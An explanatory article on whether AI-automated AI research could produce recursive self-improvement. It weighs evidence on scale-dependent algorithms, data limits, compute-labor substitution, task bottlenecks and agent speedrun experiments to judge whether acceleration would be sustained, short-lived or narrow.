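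Ho objects that the total relies on experiments that used fewer than 10^18 operations, and fewer than 10^17 for the LSTMs, so the curves have to be extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude. Even with the curves fixed at a measured point, a 25 percent change in the difference between their slopes moves the total to anywhere from 485 to 35,860. The 22,000-fold estimate is uncertain too, and correcting it for statistical bias might reduce it by a factor of ten. Cunningham and colleagues write that the paper shows "conclusively" that the simple product is wrong. That seems fair for the small models tested, where the difference in slopes is clear, but the size of the effect in frontier models is an extrapolation.

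The effect could also be larger than Gundlach and colleagues think. They assume that mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their parameters for each token, give a constant twofold gain. James Tillman's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, cites later studies that found gains of 7-fold and 20-fold, which grow with compute.

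Using figures from an earlier version of Gundlach's paper, Tillman calculates that efficiency would have doubled about every 13 months if training compute had stayed at 10^18 operations, compared with every 7 months as budgets actually grew. If progress at fixed compute is about half as fast, Eth and Davidson's r, the return to research effort, should also be about half as large. Their range of 1 to 4 would become 0.5 to 2, and acceleration would be expected in only part of that range.

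### When better algorithms need more compute

Paradigm says that its game incorporates a model from Gundlach and colleagues' work, without giving the equation. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues show what scale dependence could do in an extreme case:

C = min(A, T) × T

The expression min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. Capabilities rise in proportion to A until A reaches T, after which better algorithms add nothing unless training compute also grows.

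| Algorithms (A) | Training compute (T) | Capabilities if C = A × T | Capabilities if C = min(A, T) × T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 20,000 | 400 |

With T at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capabilities in both models. Raising A further to 1,000 multiplies capabilities by another hundred in the simple product but has no effect in the extreme model. In the last row, doubling compute quadruples capabilities in the extreme model, because the laboratory gets more chips and can also use more of what its researchers already know.

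Beyond A = 10, the elasticity of capabilities with respect to algorithms is zero, so the core feedback loop has zero strength, however good the models are at research. In the earlier illustration, only the self-feedback loop's 0.4 would remain, far below the threshold of 1.

Nobody thinks the real relationship is this abrupt, and Cunningham and colleagues suggest that even the historical pattern may be misleading. Researchers may have found methods suited to large training runs because compute was growing, an example of what economists call directed technical change. A laboratory that expects far more chips next year has little reason to look for methods that help only small runs, and a laboratory without those chips could not test methods meant for large runs. If compute stopped growing, human or AI researchers might try to get more out of small runs, as academic laboratories already do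 to some extent.

Ho accepts that this is possible but suspects it is hard, since otherwise researchers would probably have found such methods already. The gains of less than 100-fold at small scale support his doubt. But the laboratories with the most money and talent had little reason to work on small models, so those gains don't show what a determined effort could achieve. The historical data can't settle the question, because frontier laboratories have never gone through a long period with fixed compute and strong reasons to improve anyway.

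Tillman adds that scale dependence could also make rapid progress more likely. If larger training runs make new kinds of algorithms useful, many of those algorithms may still be undiscovered when AI takes over the research. A laboratory whose compute stopped growing at 10^32 operations per training run might then have far more algorithms left to find than one that stopped at 10^27. He thinks the finding can reasonably move a forecast in either direction.

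All of this evidence concerns pretraining, but much recent progress has come from the reinforcement learning that follows it, in which models practice tasks and training rewards success. Tillman expects reinforcement learning to depend on scale too, because a model that never succeeds has nothing to learn from, but he knows of no conclusive measurement of this effect.

### Whether data will run short

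Suppose the laboratory in the worked case has a hundred times the budget but cannot find more text. If it spends everything on a larger model, with 10 trillion parameters and the same 2 trillion tokens, the avoidable loss falls from 0.22 to 0.16. With ten times as much text, the same budget could have reduced it to 0.11. Without more text, even an infinitely large model could not get below 0.15, the data term. The laboratory could train on the same text repeatedly, but Hoffmann and colleagues never completed a full pass through their data, so their formula doesn't show how much repetition would help. Overtraining requires even more text.

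Better data can partly replace more data. To measure its contribution, Patel and Han trained small models that paired designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years. At 10^19 training operations, the improvement in data was worth 12 times as much compute, while the improvement in model design was worth only 3.7 times as much. This fits Gundlach and colleagues' finding that most changes to the transformer brought small gains, though they ran no experiments on data.

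These results may be a poor guide to frontier models. Large models, unlike small ones, can train on a lot of mediocre text without much harm, so careful filtering probably helps large models less. Patel and Han also argue that better designs mattered mainly because they made very large training runs possible, a benefit that an experiment on small models cannot show. Most of the datasets tested were selections from the same web crawl. Developers can keep choosing better parts of that crawl, but the gains will eventually run out.

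*Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, by Beren Millidge, goes further, arguing that better data accounts for most of what researchers call algorithmic progress. If he is right, the effect on RSI depends on whether AI can keep improving the data. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt points out that AI systems could automate much of this work by training models on different data and keeping whichever data works best. They could also write new training text, but Patel and Han did not test whether such synthetic data can extend a dataset without making models worse. Distillation, a common shortcut, trains a smaller model on a larger model's output. It saves a great deal of compute, but the larger model must already exist, so Ho notes that distillation cannot by itself advance the frontier.

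Data may not become a bottleneck if algorithms keep needing less of it. As evidence for this, Cunningham and colleagues cite the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which found that most progress in pretraining came from using data more efficiently. Ho now calls this evidence weak, because the uncertainty is very wide and small changes to the statistical fit can reverse the result.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) makes the fullest case that data limits will slow acceleration without stopping it. Forethought accepts that shortages of good text already reduce the gains from larger pretraining runs, and expects two more problems once AI does the research. First, developers now improve their data largely by collecting what human experts know, and that source runs out when models surpass the experts. Second, AI systems will invent methods that no textbooks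 or code cover, and current models need many examples to master a new idea.

Forethought argues that these problems make every step harder by about the same proportion. Suppose three successive improvements would have taken 12, 8 and 5.3 months. If poor data makes each take 50 percent longer, they take 18, 12 and 8 months, and progress still accelerates.

The conclusion depends on the penalty staying constant. If it compounds, so that the steps take 1.5, 2.25 and 3.4 times as long, each lasts about 18 months and the acceleration disappears. A growing penalty seems plausible if each generation of models moves further from anything people have written about. Forethought answers that AI systems will learn to learn from fewer examples, which would remove much of the penalty. Human learning shows that this is possible, but Forethought concedes that it is unclear how much language models have improved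 at this so far.

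## How a scarce input holds research back

Inputs other than data can also run short. Paradigm's first lesson from its work on the game and the explorer is that "weak links dominate." Paradigm believes a shortage of chips for experiments would limit even an AI that is better than any human researcher. How much it would limit the AI depends on whether extra thinking can make up for missing experiments.

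### Complements and substitutes

Buses and drivers are complements, because a company with ten buses gains little by hiring a hundred drivers. Gas and coal are substitutes if a power company can burn more of one when the other runs short. Most pairs of inputs fall between these cases, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If researchers' pay rises by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a laboratory that minimizes its costs will raise its ratio of compute to researchers by σ percent. Economists call inputs complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

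The usual formula is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply it to AI research:

R = [γ × E^ρ + (1−γ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ−1)/σ

R is research effort, which replaces labor in Jones's equation for the pace of discovery. E is experimental compute, and L is cognitive labor from people or AI systems. The weight γ, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of compute relative to labor. The exponent ρ is σ rewritten to shorten the formula, and it is negative when the inputs are complements and positive when they are substitutes. When σ is 1, the formula becomes E^γ × L^(1−γ), known as the Cobb-Douglas function. Doubling both inputs doubles R for any value of σ.

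Suppose the two weights are equal and both inputs start at 1, so research effort, R, is also 1. AI then multiplies cognitive labor by 1,000 while the chips for experiments stay the same. If σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and research effort rises to 1/(0.5 + 0.5/1,000), or just under 2. If σ is 2, ρ is 0.5 and research effort rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × √1,000)², or about 266.

| Increase in cognitive labor | Research effort if σ = 0.5 | If σ = 1 | If σ = 2 |
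|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 2 | unlimited | unlimited |

When σ is 0.5, the first tenfold increase in labor produces most of the possible gain in research effort. The elasticity of research effort with respect to labor starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.001 when labor has grown a thousandfold. Because this elasticity is a factor in the core feedback loop, a loop that is strong enough to cause acceleration at first can weaken to almost nothing, producing only a temporary burst of acceleration.

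The burst could still be large. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Tom Davidson considers a ρ of −0.2, or a σ of about 0.83. Compute and labor are still complements at that value, but unlimited superintelligent labor would speed up software progress about 30-fold, whereas the ceiling is 2-fold when σ is 0.5. A modest change in σ can therefore raise the ceiling a great deal.

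### Why the remaining tasks govern growth

Research and production consist of many tasks, and machines take them over gradually. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) models an economy in which every task is essential. Jones is the economist behind the research equation, and Tonetti gave Paradigm feedback on its release. The "weak links in automation" among the game's ingredients probably refer to this line of work.

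In Jones and Tonetti's model, a machine can fully replace a person on any single task, but tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.3. Firms automate a task when a machine becomes the cheaper way to do it. If an hour of labor costs $40 and an hour of machine time costs $10, a firm switches to the machine once it does more than a quarter as much per hour as a person. Firms therefore start with the tasks where machines have the greatest advantage over people, and automate more as machines improve or wages rise. Jones and Tonetti also assume that the next tasks to be automated use a lot of labor on average. They cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks hard for people, such as chess, tend to be easy for machines, and vice versa.

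When a machine first replaces a person, the two cost the same, so the switch alone adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, because machines improve faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that the difference in American private business since 1950 has been at least 3.6 percentage points a year. Machines' share of costs averaged 35 percent, and 35 percent of 3.6 is about 1.3 points, enough to account for all of the 1.2 percent annual growth in productivity.

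When tasks are complements, the tasks that become cheap take up a shrinking share of costs. Computers' share of business income in the United States has fallen from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent, even though computing power grew rapidly. Unless machines keep taking over new tasks, people's work takes up a growing share of costs, and overall growth falls towards the rate at which people improve. Jones and Tonetti calculate that if firms had automated no new tasks after 1950, productivity growth in private business up to 2023 would have been at least 87 percent lower.

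They also work out what perfect automation of only some tasks would achieve. If those tasks account for a share s of costs, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software makes up about 2 percent of American GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2 percent if σ is 0.5 and by less than 1 percent if it is 0.3. If cognitive work is a third of GDP, automating all of it perfectly would raise GDP by just under a fifth at a σ of 0.3. The same formula gives the ceiling of 2 in the table, where labor's share and σ are both 0.5.

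These calculations leave the other tasks unchanged. Jones and Tonetti then simulate an economy in which automation also speeds up research, which leads to more automation. If machines keep improving at the rate they have in private business generally, growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth reaches 9.6 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite shortly before 2060. Even a small set of tasks that machines can never do would prevent this, and growth would eventually fall to about 0.5 percent. In the slower simulation, the paths with and without such tasks look the same for 75 years, so it would be hard to tell early from economic statistics which path the economy was on.

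The figures come from a draft dated March 2026, and Jones and Tonetti warn that they may change. *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a July blog post by Bayesian Investor, quotes 13 percent growth by 2040 from another version of the paper. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 percent, on the view that automation will come sooner. The historical results depend on estimates from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which Jones and Tonetti had list the tasks in each industry and estimate when machines took them over. If automation happened at half the estimated pace, machines' minimum advantage over people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

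### Human judgment

Tadepalli applies the same reasoning to AI research. Suppose AI can do 90 percent of a laboratory's research tasks, AI labor is unlimited, and all the human staff move to the remaining tenth. With an elasticity of 0.61 between tasks, Tadepalli's central value, the laboratory could do at most about 370 times as much research as its staff could alone. With Jones and Tonetti's value of 0.3, the limit is about 27 times. If AI can do only half the tasks, these limits fall to about 6 and 3 times. Models of AI-driven growth generally use values from 0.5 to 0.67, but these come from economy-wide estimates of how easily capital replaces labor, and AI research may be quite different.

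The tenth left to humans might be mostly judgment. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of inverting a matrix, a routine calculation that computers do quickly. People still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. Researchers often call this ability "taste", and Cunningham and colleagues cite its absence as one reason a shortage of human labor could hold back a laboratory full of AI agents.

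The evidence on whether AI lacks taste is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite one study in which AI-generated research ideas were rated highly compared with people's, and another that found AI weak at both choosing ideas and carrying them out. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, AI systems sometimes predict better than experts which ideas will succeed. Yet GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can solve in hours or days. So taste may not be AI's last weakness, and some of the work left to people could be debugging.

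### How much compute goes to experiments

Tadepalli's limits assume that researchers never wait for chips to run experiments. In practice experiments take a large part of a laboratory's budget. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compare the cost of the runs that produced released models with all spending on compute for research and development:

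| Company | R&D compute spending | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The two Chinese companies' total spending figures come from their IPO prospectuses. OpenAI's total is less certain. Epoch AI pieced it together from press reports of investor documents, which included projections for the last months of 2024, and had to guess how OpenAI spread its research costs over several years. The costs of the final runs are estimates for all three companies.

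The rest of the money paid for synthetic data and unreleased models as well as for testing ideas. A dollar spent on experiments also probably buys less computation than a dollar spent on a final run, because chips sit idle while researchers fix bugs or wait between jobs. Still, exploration clearly costs these companies far more than the final runs.

The 2024 split may also be out of date. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

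To estimate σ, economists need to see how laboratories respond when the price of compute changes relative to the price of labor. High spending on experiments shows that laboratories value them, but they might still be able to manage with fewer. A company that spends heavily on gas, for example, may switch to coal when gas becomes expensive.

### Two estimates from the same laboratories

Whitfill and Wu estimated how much compute per employee rose as compute became cheaper relative to wages, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They collected headcounts, wages, chip rental prices and estimates of training compute, which gave them 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

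In the first specification, the inputs to research are labor and the raw quantity of compute. As compute became much cheaper relative to researchers, the laboratories used much more of it per employee. The resulting estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor, is 2.58, which makes them strong substitutes.

The second specification replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a laboratory can run at close to the size of its largest models. If a full-size training run takes 100 units of compute and the laboratory has 200 units for research, it can run two full-size experiments. If both quantities grow tenfold, it can still run only two. Measured this way, experiments became more expensive relative to researchers, because training runs grew faster than chip prices fell. Laboratories nevertheless devoted a growing share of their spending to compute, as they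 would if people could not replace experiments. The estimate of σ is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labor adds nothing without extra experiments.

Whether an explosion is plausible depends on the choice between the two specifications. If σ is above 1, Whitfill and Wu's condition for an explosion is the usual one, that r, the return to research effort, exceeds 1. If σ is below 1, fixed compute caps research effort, and an explosion requires the self-feedback loop to exceed 1 by itself. If the loop did exceed 1, human researchers could have set off an explosion without help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

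Their data can't settle the question, mainly because they had no direct figures for research compute. They relied on a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company in every year. In the second specification, this assumption holds the number of full-size experiments constant, so the data contain no variation in the input whose scarcity is in question. Denain and Wu's later figures also suggest that much of what the press report counted as training was exploration. If the assumed ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, the two estimates of σ would not be affected, but if the true ratio changed over time, it could distort both.

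The estimate of 2.58 is also fragile. A different way of measuring compute prices gives 0.89, on the complements side of the threshold, though Whitfill and Wu report "qualitatively similar" results from their alternative calculations. Using only the years from 2020 gives 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, which is consistent with either side.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) consider the middle case, where σ is 1. They estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of OpenAI's research spending. More AI labor improves only the remaining third of the formula, so r has to exceed 3 for software progress to accelerate. Their central estimates of r for three fields of AI range from about 1.2 to 1.9. Limited compute can therefore prevent an explosion even when it doesn't put an absolute limit on research.

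### Whether AI researchers could manage with the same chips

The argument that compute will limit research rests on the need to test ideas at full scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that some gains grow with scale, which is one reason to expect small tests to mislead. If useful experiments must be as large as the latest training runs, a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips can run only a fixed number of them, however many AI researchers it has. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* concludes from the limited data that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments had to grow in proportion to frontier training runs.

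Learning from smaller experiments could ease the shortage of compute. A laboratory that can predict full-scale results from runs a thousandth of the size can do 1,000 experiments with the compute one full-scale run would use. Researchers already make some predictions from very small runs, and AI may find better ways to do so. But in Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed 1,000-fold gain raises the ceiling on research effort without removing it, so the condition for an intelligence explosion stays the same. To keep accelerating, AI researchers would have to find ways to learn from ever smaller runs.

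They could also choose their experiments better. Suppose one idea in twenty works, and more careful thought before each test raises this to one in five. The laboratory then finds four times as many improvements with the same chips. This gain is limited too, since the success rate can't exceed 100%. But careful design might get more information out of each test.

If better algorithms halve the computation needed both to train and to run a model of given ability, the same chips support twice as many experiments and twice as many AI researchers. Because both inputs double, research effort doubles whatever the value of σ, and acceleration again requires only that r exceed 1. Whitfill and Wu's second specification rules this out, because better algorithms also improve the largest models. A laboratory that must test its ideas on models as good as its latest one therefore gains no extra tests. The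 disagreement is about whether researchers can keep learning from models of a fixed ability or need models that keep up with the frontier.

A laboratory can also move chips from running AI researchers to running experiments. Suppose σ is 0.5, all the labor comes from AI, and the chips are split equally at first. If each AI researcher becomes 1,000 times as productive, research effort is highest with about 97 percent of the chips in experiments. It then rises almost fourfold, compared with twofold if the split stays equal, but this is still far less than the thousandfold gain in productivity. OpenAI has recently moved in the other direction. Cunningham and colleagues quote its July 2026 statement that the share of research compute used for internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests that OpenAI still had too little AI labor, although the share may have started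 close to zero.

The ratio of labor to compute in AI research has changed by orders of magnitude without either input becoming a hard bottleneck, which gives some support to the view that compute won't bottleneck research. In the discussion of *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson found this a compelling objection to the simple formula with raw compute, and took it as a reason to think ρ is above −0.2. He found it less compelling if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, because their number has changed much less than the amount of raw compute.

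### Experiments that could settle it

Ho and Whitfill propose giving randomly chosen researchers different compute budgets and comparing how many improvements they find. They also propose testing whether algorithms discovered in small runs still work in large ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories randomly vary both labor and compute between teams. Since this would be expensive, they offer two cheaper alternatives. A laboratory could vary AI labor instead of human labor, or ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

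The survey would be easy to run but probably hard to interpret. In the worked case, doubling labor raises research effort by 33 percent if σ is 0.5 and by 46 percent if it is 2, and managers' guesses are unlikely to be precise enough to tell these apart. The difference becomes obvious only when one input grows at least tenfold. A tenfold increase raises effort to 1.8 times its original level if σ is 0.5 and 4.3 times if it is 2. Besides its price, AI labor therefore has the advantage that a laboratory can give one team ten times as many agents as another without hiring anyone. But if the team with more agents found few extra improvements, the reason might be the agents' poor judgment rather than a shortage of chips. The experimenters would also have to vary the compute to tell which.

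Ideas are hardest to test at the frontier, because checking that one works in the largest training runs requires a run of that size. Ho and Whitfill note that few organizations can pay for one. The companies that can would have to divert chips from building their next model.

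## Why acceleration may stop early or stay within AI research

Paradigm's second lesson from the game and explorer is that recursive self-improvement may come in spurts. Progress could speed up by itself for a time, then stop long before intelligence reaches any physical limit. Paradigm thinks this is likely if compute remains a bottleneck. But even a laboratory with plenty of chips can slow down if its models are good at improving only some of the algorithms it depends on. Cunningham and colleagues describe two causes besides compute, both related to the algorithms themselves.

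### Growth spurts and ceilings

Suppose that training a model requires two algorithms and that their computing costs add up. Efficiency is the inverse of cost, so

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

where A is overall efficiency and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two algorithms. AI helps improve only the second, and the first stays fixed. If both start at 1, each costs one unit of compute, the total is two units, and overall efficiency is 0.50. A tenfold gain in the second algorithm cuts its cost to 0.1 and raises overall efficiency to 0.91. Another tenfold gain raises it only to 0.99, and no further gain can take it past 1, because the first algorithm still costs a full unit.

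In that case, overall efficiency could at most double. A spurt needs an earlier start, when the algorithm that AI can improve still uses most of the compute. Suppose that algorithm uses 20 units of compute for every unit the other uses, and overall efficiency is growing by 50 percent a year. As in the earlier illustrations, the self-feedback elasticity is 0.4. Each 1 percent gain in overall efficiency also makes AI speed up discovery by 1 percent. If AI could improve both algorithms equally, the total elasticity would be 1.4, far above the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration.

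| Cost of the algorithm AI improves | Cost of the other algorithm | Overall efficiency | Growth of overall efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 0.05 | 50% a year |
| 4 | 1 | 0.20 | 67% a year |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 46% a year |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.91 | 4% a year |

Growth accelerates until the improvable algorithm's share of the cost has fallen to 80 percent, then slows almost to a halt. A 1 percent improvement in that algorithm raises overall efficiency by 0.95 percent at first, but by only 0.09 percent in the last row. These smaller gains also give AI less of a boost for finding the next improvement.

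Acceleration can resume if AI learns to improve the first algorithm too. Until then, if human researchers make that algorithm 10 percent more efficient every year, overall efficiency will eventually grow at about 10 percent a year, however good AI becomes at improving the second.

The other cause is that some algorithms can only improve so much. Kernels are the small programs that carry out a model's basic arithmetic on a chip. If a kernel uses 50 percent of the chip's capacity, perfecting it can at most double its speed. Google's AlphaEvolve, a coding agent, made one important kernel for training the Gemini models 23 percent faster. A kernel that started at 50 percent would have room for three gains of that size in a row, but not a fourth. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may still have much room to improve, so the length of a spurt depends partly on which kind of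 algorithm AI is good at improving.

### The apple-picking model

Progress can also stall within a single algorithm. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a short robot in an orchard. The robot picks quickly and cheaply but can reach only the low apples, while people pick slowly at every height. Each apple is a possible improvement to the algorithm. In their model,

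share of apples left = b × e^(−hH − gG) + (1−b) × e^(−hH)

where b is the share of apples within the robot's reach, H and G are spending on humans and agents, and h and g are the rates at which each finds the apples that remain. The first term is the low apples, which both pick. The second is the high apples, which only people can pick.

Suppose a tree has 100 apples, 30 of them low. Each $1,000 spent on the robot brings in half of the remaining low apples, and each $1,000 spent on people brings in 5 percent of all remaining apples.

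| Spending | Apples picked by the robot alone | Apples picked by people alone |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 15 | 5 |
| $3,000 | 26 | 14 |
| $7,000 | 30 | 30 |
| $14,000 | 30 | 51 |

An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which the agent and people achieve the same amount, which is about $7,000 for the apple-picking robot. The robot picks more apples than people for the same money only below that budget. Running it a second time adds almost nothing. A sensible laboratory would stop spending on the robot well before the horizon, at about $2,400, because each dollar after that picks more apples if it goes to people.

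In the orchard model, a better AI is a taller robot. It quickly clears the newly reachable apples, and then progress drops back to the human pace. In the core feedback loop, a more capable AI speeds up research for as long as the laboratory uses it, because a single number represents the state of an algorithm. In the orchard, progress depends on which improvements are left as well as how many the laboratory has already made. Cunningham and Shetty expect real progress to look smoother than a series of jumps, because companies release models often, human discoveries open up new work for agents, and AI also helps people directly.

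In the self-improvement version of the model, the apples each robot picks make the next robot taller. Suppose one robot is 10 centimeters taller than the last and reaches 12 new apples, and each new apple adds a centimeter to the next robot's height. The next robot gains 12 centimeters, the one after that gains 14.4, and progress accelerates. If the robots then reach a barer part of the tree, with only 8 apples for every 10 centimeters, each gains less height than the one before. Acceleration therefore lasts only while simple improvements are dense enough just above the current AI model's reach.

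Cunningham and Shetty call this version a proof of concept. Its main weakness is that a low apple is defined only as one the agent can find, so nobody can tell how high an agent can reach until it stops picking. Their estimates of agents' reach in March 2026 range from about a week to about a month of professional work, based on what they call "a very loose reading of the evidence".

### Where agents level off

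The collected examples suggest that agents mostly find shallow improvements. Andrej Karpathy let an agent work on a small language model for about two days. The agent tried around 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the time needed to match GPT-2 by about 11 percent. Karpathy had missed these changes, but they were mostly adjustments to settings, and he did not consider them novel research.

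METR ran its NanoGPT experiment to try to measure an expenditure horizon, and Cunningham and colleagues cite it as a sign that the inference loop is weak. Volunteers compete to train this small model as fast as possible on eight chips, and by March 2026 they had cut the time from 45 minutes to about 86 seconds. METR gave six AI models that month's program, 32 chips and up to $10,000 each for chips and inference, with runs lasting up to five days. To estimate the cost of human progress, the researchers interviewed two leading contributors, who had spent about 140 hours on six improvements worth 9.8 percent in total. METR's rough figure of $2,500 for each 1 percent is based largely on these interviews and an assumed wage of $150 an hour.

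Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, found nothing that survived retesting. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, making training about 1.5 percent faster, with an expenditure horizon of $3,300. GPT-5.5 managed about 1 percent and $2,300. The competition's maintainer would have accepted about 70 percent of the ideas from Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but described them as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models than people's contributions tend to be. People's gains on this mature program were also small, averaging 1.6 percent across six improvements.

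The dollar figures depend heavily on the assumptions and setup behind them. If a 1 percent improvement cost people $1,000, the horizon of Opus 4.8 would fall to $120, and if it cost them $10,000, the horizon would rise to $14,400. Experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks a better setup would have been much cheaper but would not have let the agents get much further. The starting program also contained some improvements made by earlier agents, which left fewer for the tested agents to find.

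Newer models have kept improving for longer on a related task. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* reports 153 autonomous runs by 18 models on an optimizer-only version of the competition. Lower scores are better, and the starting program scores 3,290 while the best human program scores 2,600.

| Model | Share of the gap to the human record closed after 24 hours | Share closed by the end of its best run | Length of that run |
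|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days |

Fable 5 made about half of its progress after the first day, so it had not stopped improving by then. Its returns did diminish, from 280 points in the first day to about 37 a day afterward. Fable 5 also got much further than Opus 4.8, the best model in METR's experiment, as the apple-picking model would predict for a taller robot.

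But closing a gap to a human record is easier than beating one. Prime Intellect's agents started well behind the best human program, while METR's started close to the record at the time and had to find something new. The models' training data may also include published solutions. METR discarded its first runs because agents that started from an old program applied later improvements from memory. So Fable 5's result shows that agents can now sustain useful work for days, but it's weaker evidence that they can improve on the state of the art.

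Neither experiment covers people and agents working together, and a person can point an agent towards approaches it would not have tried. In METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants spent eight hours speeding up a program for fine-tuning a model, with help from either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight. A laboratory whose researchers work with its models may keep progressing after autonomous agents have stopped making progress.

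Evidence from a real laboratory shows no stall so far. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities at Anthropic advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the speedup to AI and saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of this. A spurt also looks like lasting acceleration until it peaks. In the worked case, growth rises from 50 to 67 percent a year with no sign that it will later fall to 4 percent.

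### Narrow and broad capabilities

Even if acceleration lasts, it might not reach far beyond AI laboratories. Paradigm's third lesson is that a "narrow" intelligence explosion might come first, in abilities specific to AI research or optimization that do not fully generalize. Cunningham and colleagues model this possibility by separating narrow capabilities (C₁), which help improve algorithms, from broad capabilities (C₂), which raise economic output.

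Only narrow capabilities feed back into research, so the condition for self-sustaining acceleration in algorithms is the familiar one with C₁ in place of C:

ε(Ȧ,A) + ε(Ȧ,C₁) × ε(C₁,A) > 1

Paradigm's RSI Simulator does not include broad capabilities, so an AI model could be useless to a hospital or a law firm and still improve algorithms at an increasing rate.

Whether broad capabilities accelerate as well depends on how much they gain from each improvement in algorithms, and on whether that gain shrinks. Suppose a 1 percent rise in algorithmic efficiency first raises broad capabilities by 0.5 percent, but later, when algorithms are much better, by only 0.3 percent. The elasticity has fallen. The superelasticity measures how fast it changes, as the percentage change in the elasticity for each 1 percent rise in efficiency. If it is zero, broad capabilities accelerate whenever algorithms do.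 If it is negative, algorithms need a stronger feedback loop to make up for the loss. The condition for acceleration in broad capabilities is therefore

ε(Ȧ,A) + ε(Ȧ,C₁) × ε(C₁,A) + superelasticity > 1

where the superelasticity is d log ε(C₂,A) / d log A.

The laboratory in the earlier illustration has a total elasticity of 1.1, and its efficiency grows by 50 percent a year. If the elasticity of broad capabilities is 0.5, those capabilities grow by 25 percent a year. If efficiency then rises tenfold and the superelasticity is −0.2, efficiency growth increases to 63 percent a year, but the elasticity of broad capabilities drops from 0.5 to 0.32, so their growth slows to 20 percent. The sum in the second condition is 1.1 − 0.2, or 0.9, which is below 1. Customers would see slightly slower improvement each year even as the laboratory's research accelerated.

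Cunningham and colleagues' best guess is that the superelasticity of AI capabilities as a whole is close to zero, because scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, have risen along a nearly straight line against the logarithm of training compute. They note that this may not carry over to algorithms if better algorithms help large training runs more than small ones. Benchmarks also favor work that is easy to grade, so a straight line on them is compatible with a falling elasticity for the messier work that makes up much of the economy.

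### Why easily checked work may advance first

Reinforcement learning needs a way to tell success from failure. A program can check thousands of times a day whether code passes its tests or a kernel runs faster, and the results become training signals. A choice of research direction can't be checked this way because it may take years to prove right or wrong. Computers already outperform people at many well-defined optimization problems, but the data needed for other work may be scarcer.

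The same difference exists within AI research. Agents can quickly test ways to make inference cheaper or prompts better, so Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most there. New model architectures are much harder to check. Narrow acceleration could therefore be short-lived if the hard-to-check parts of AI research hold back the rest. The paper models the two problems separately and leaves combining them to future work.

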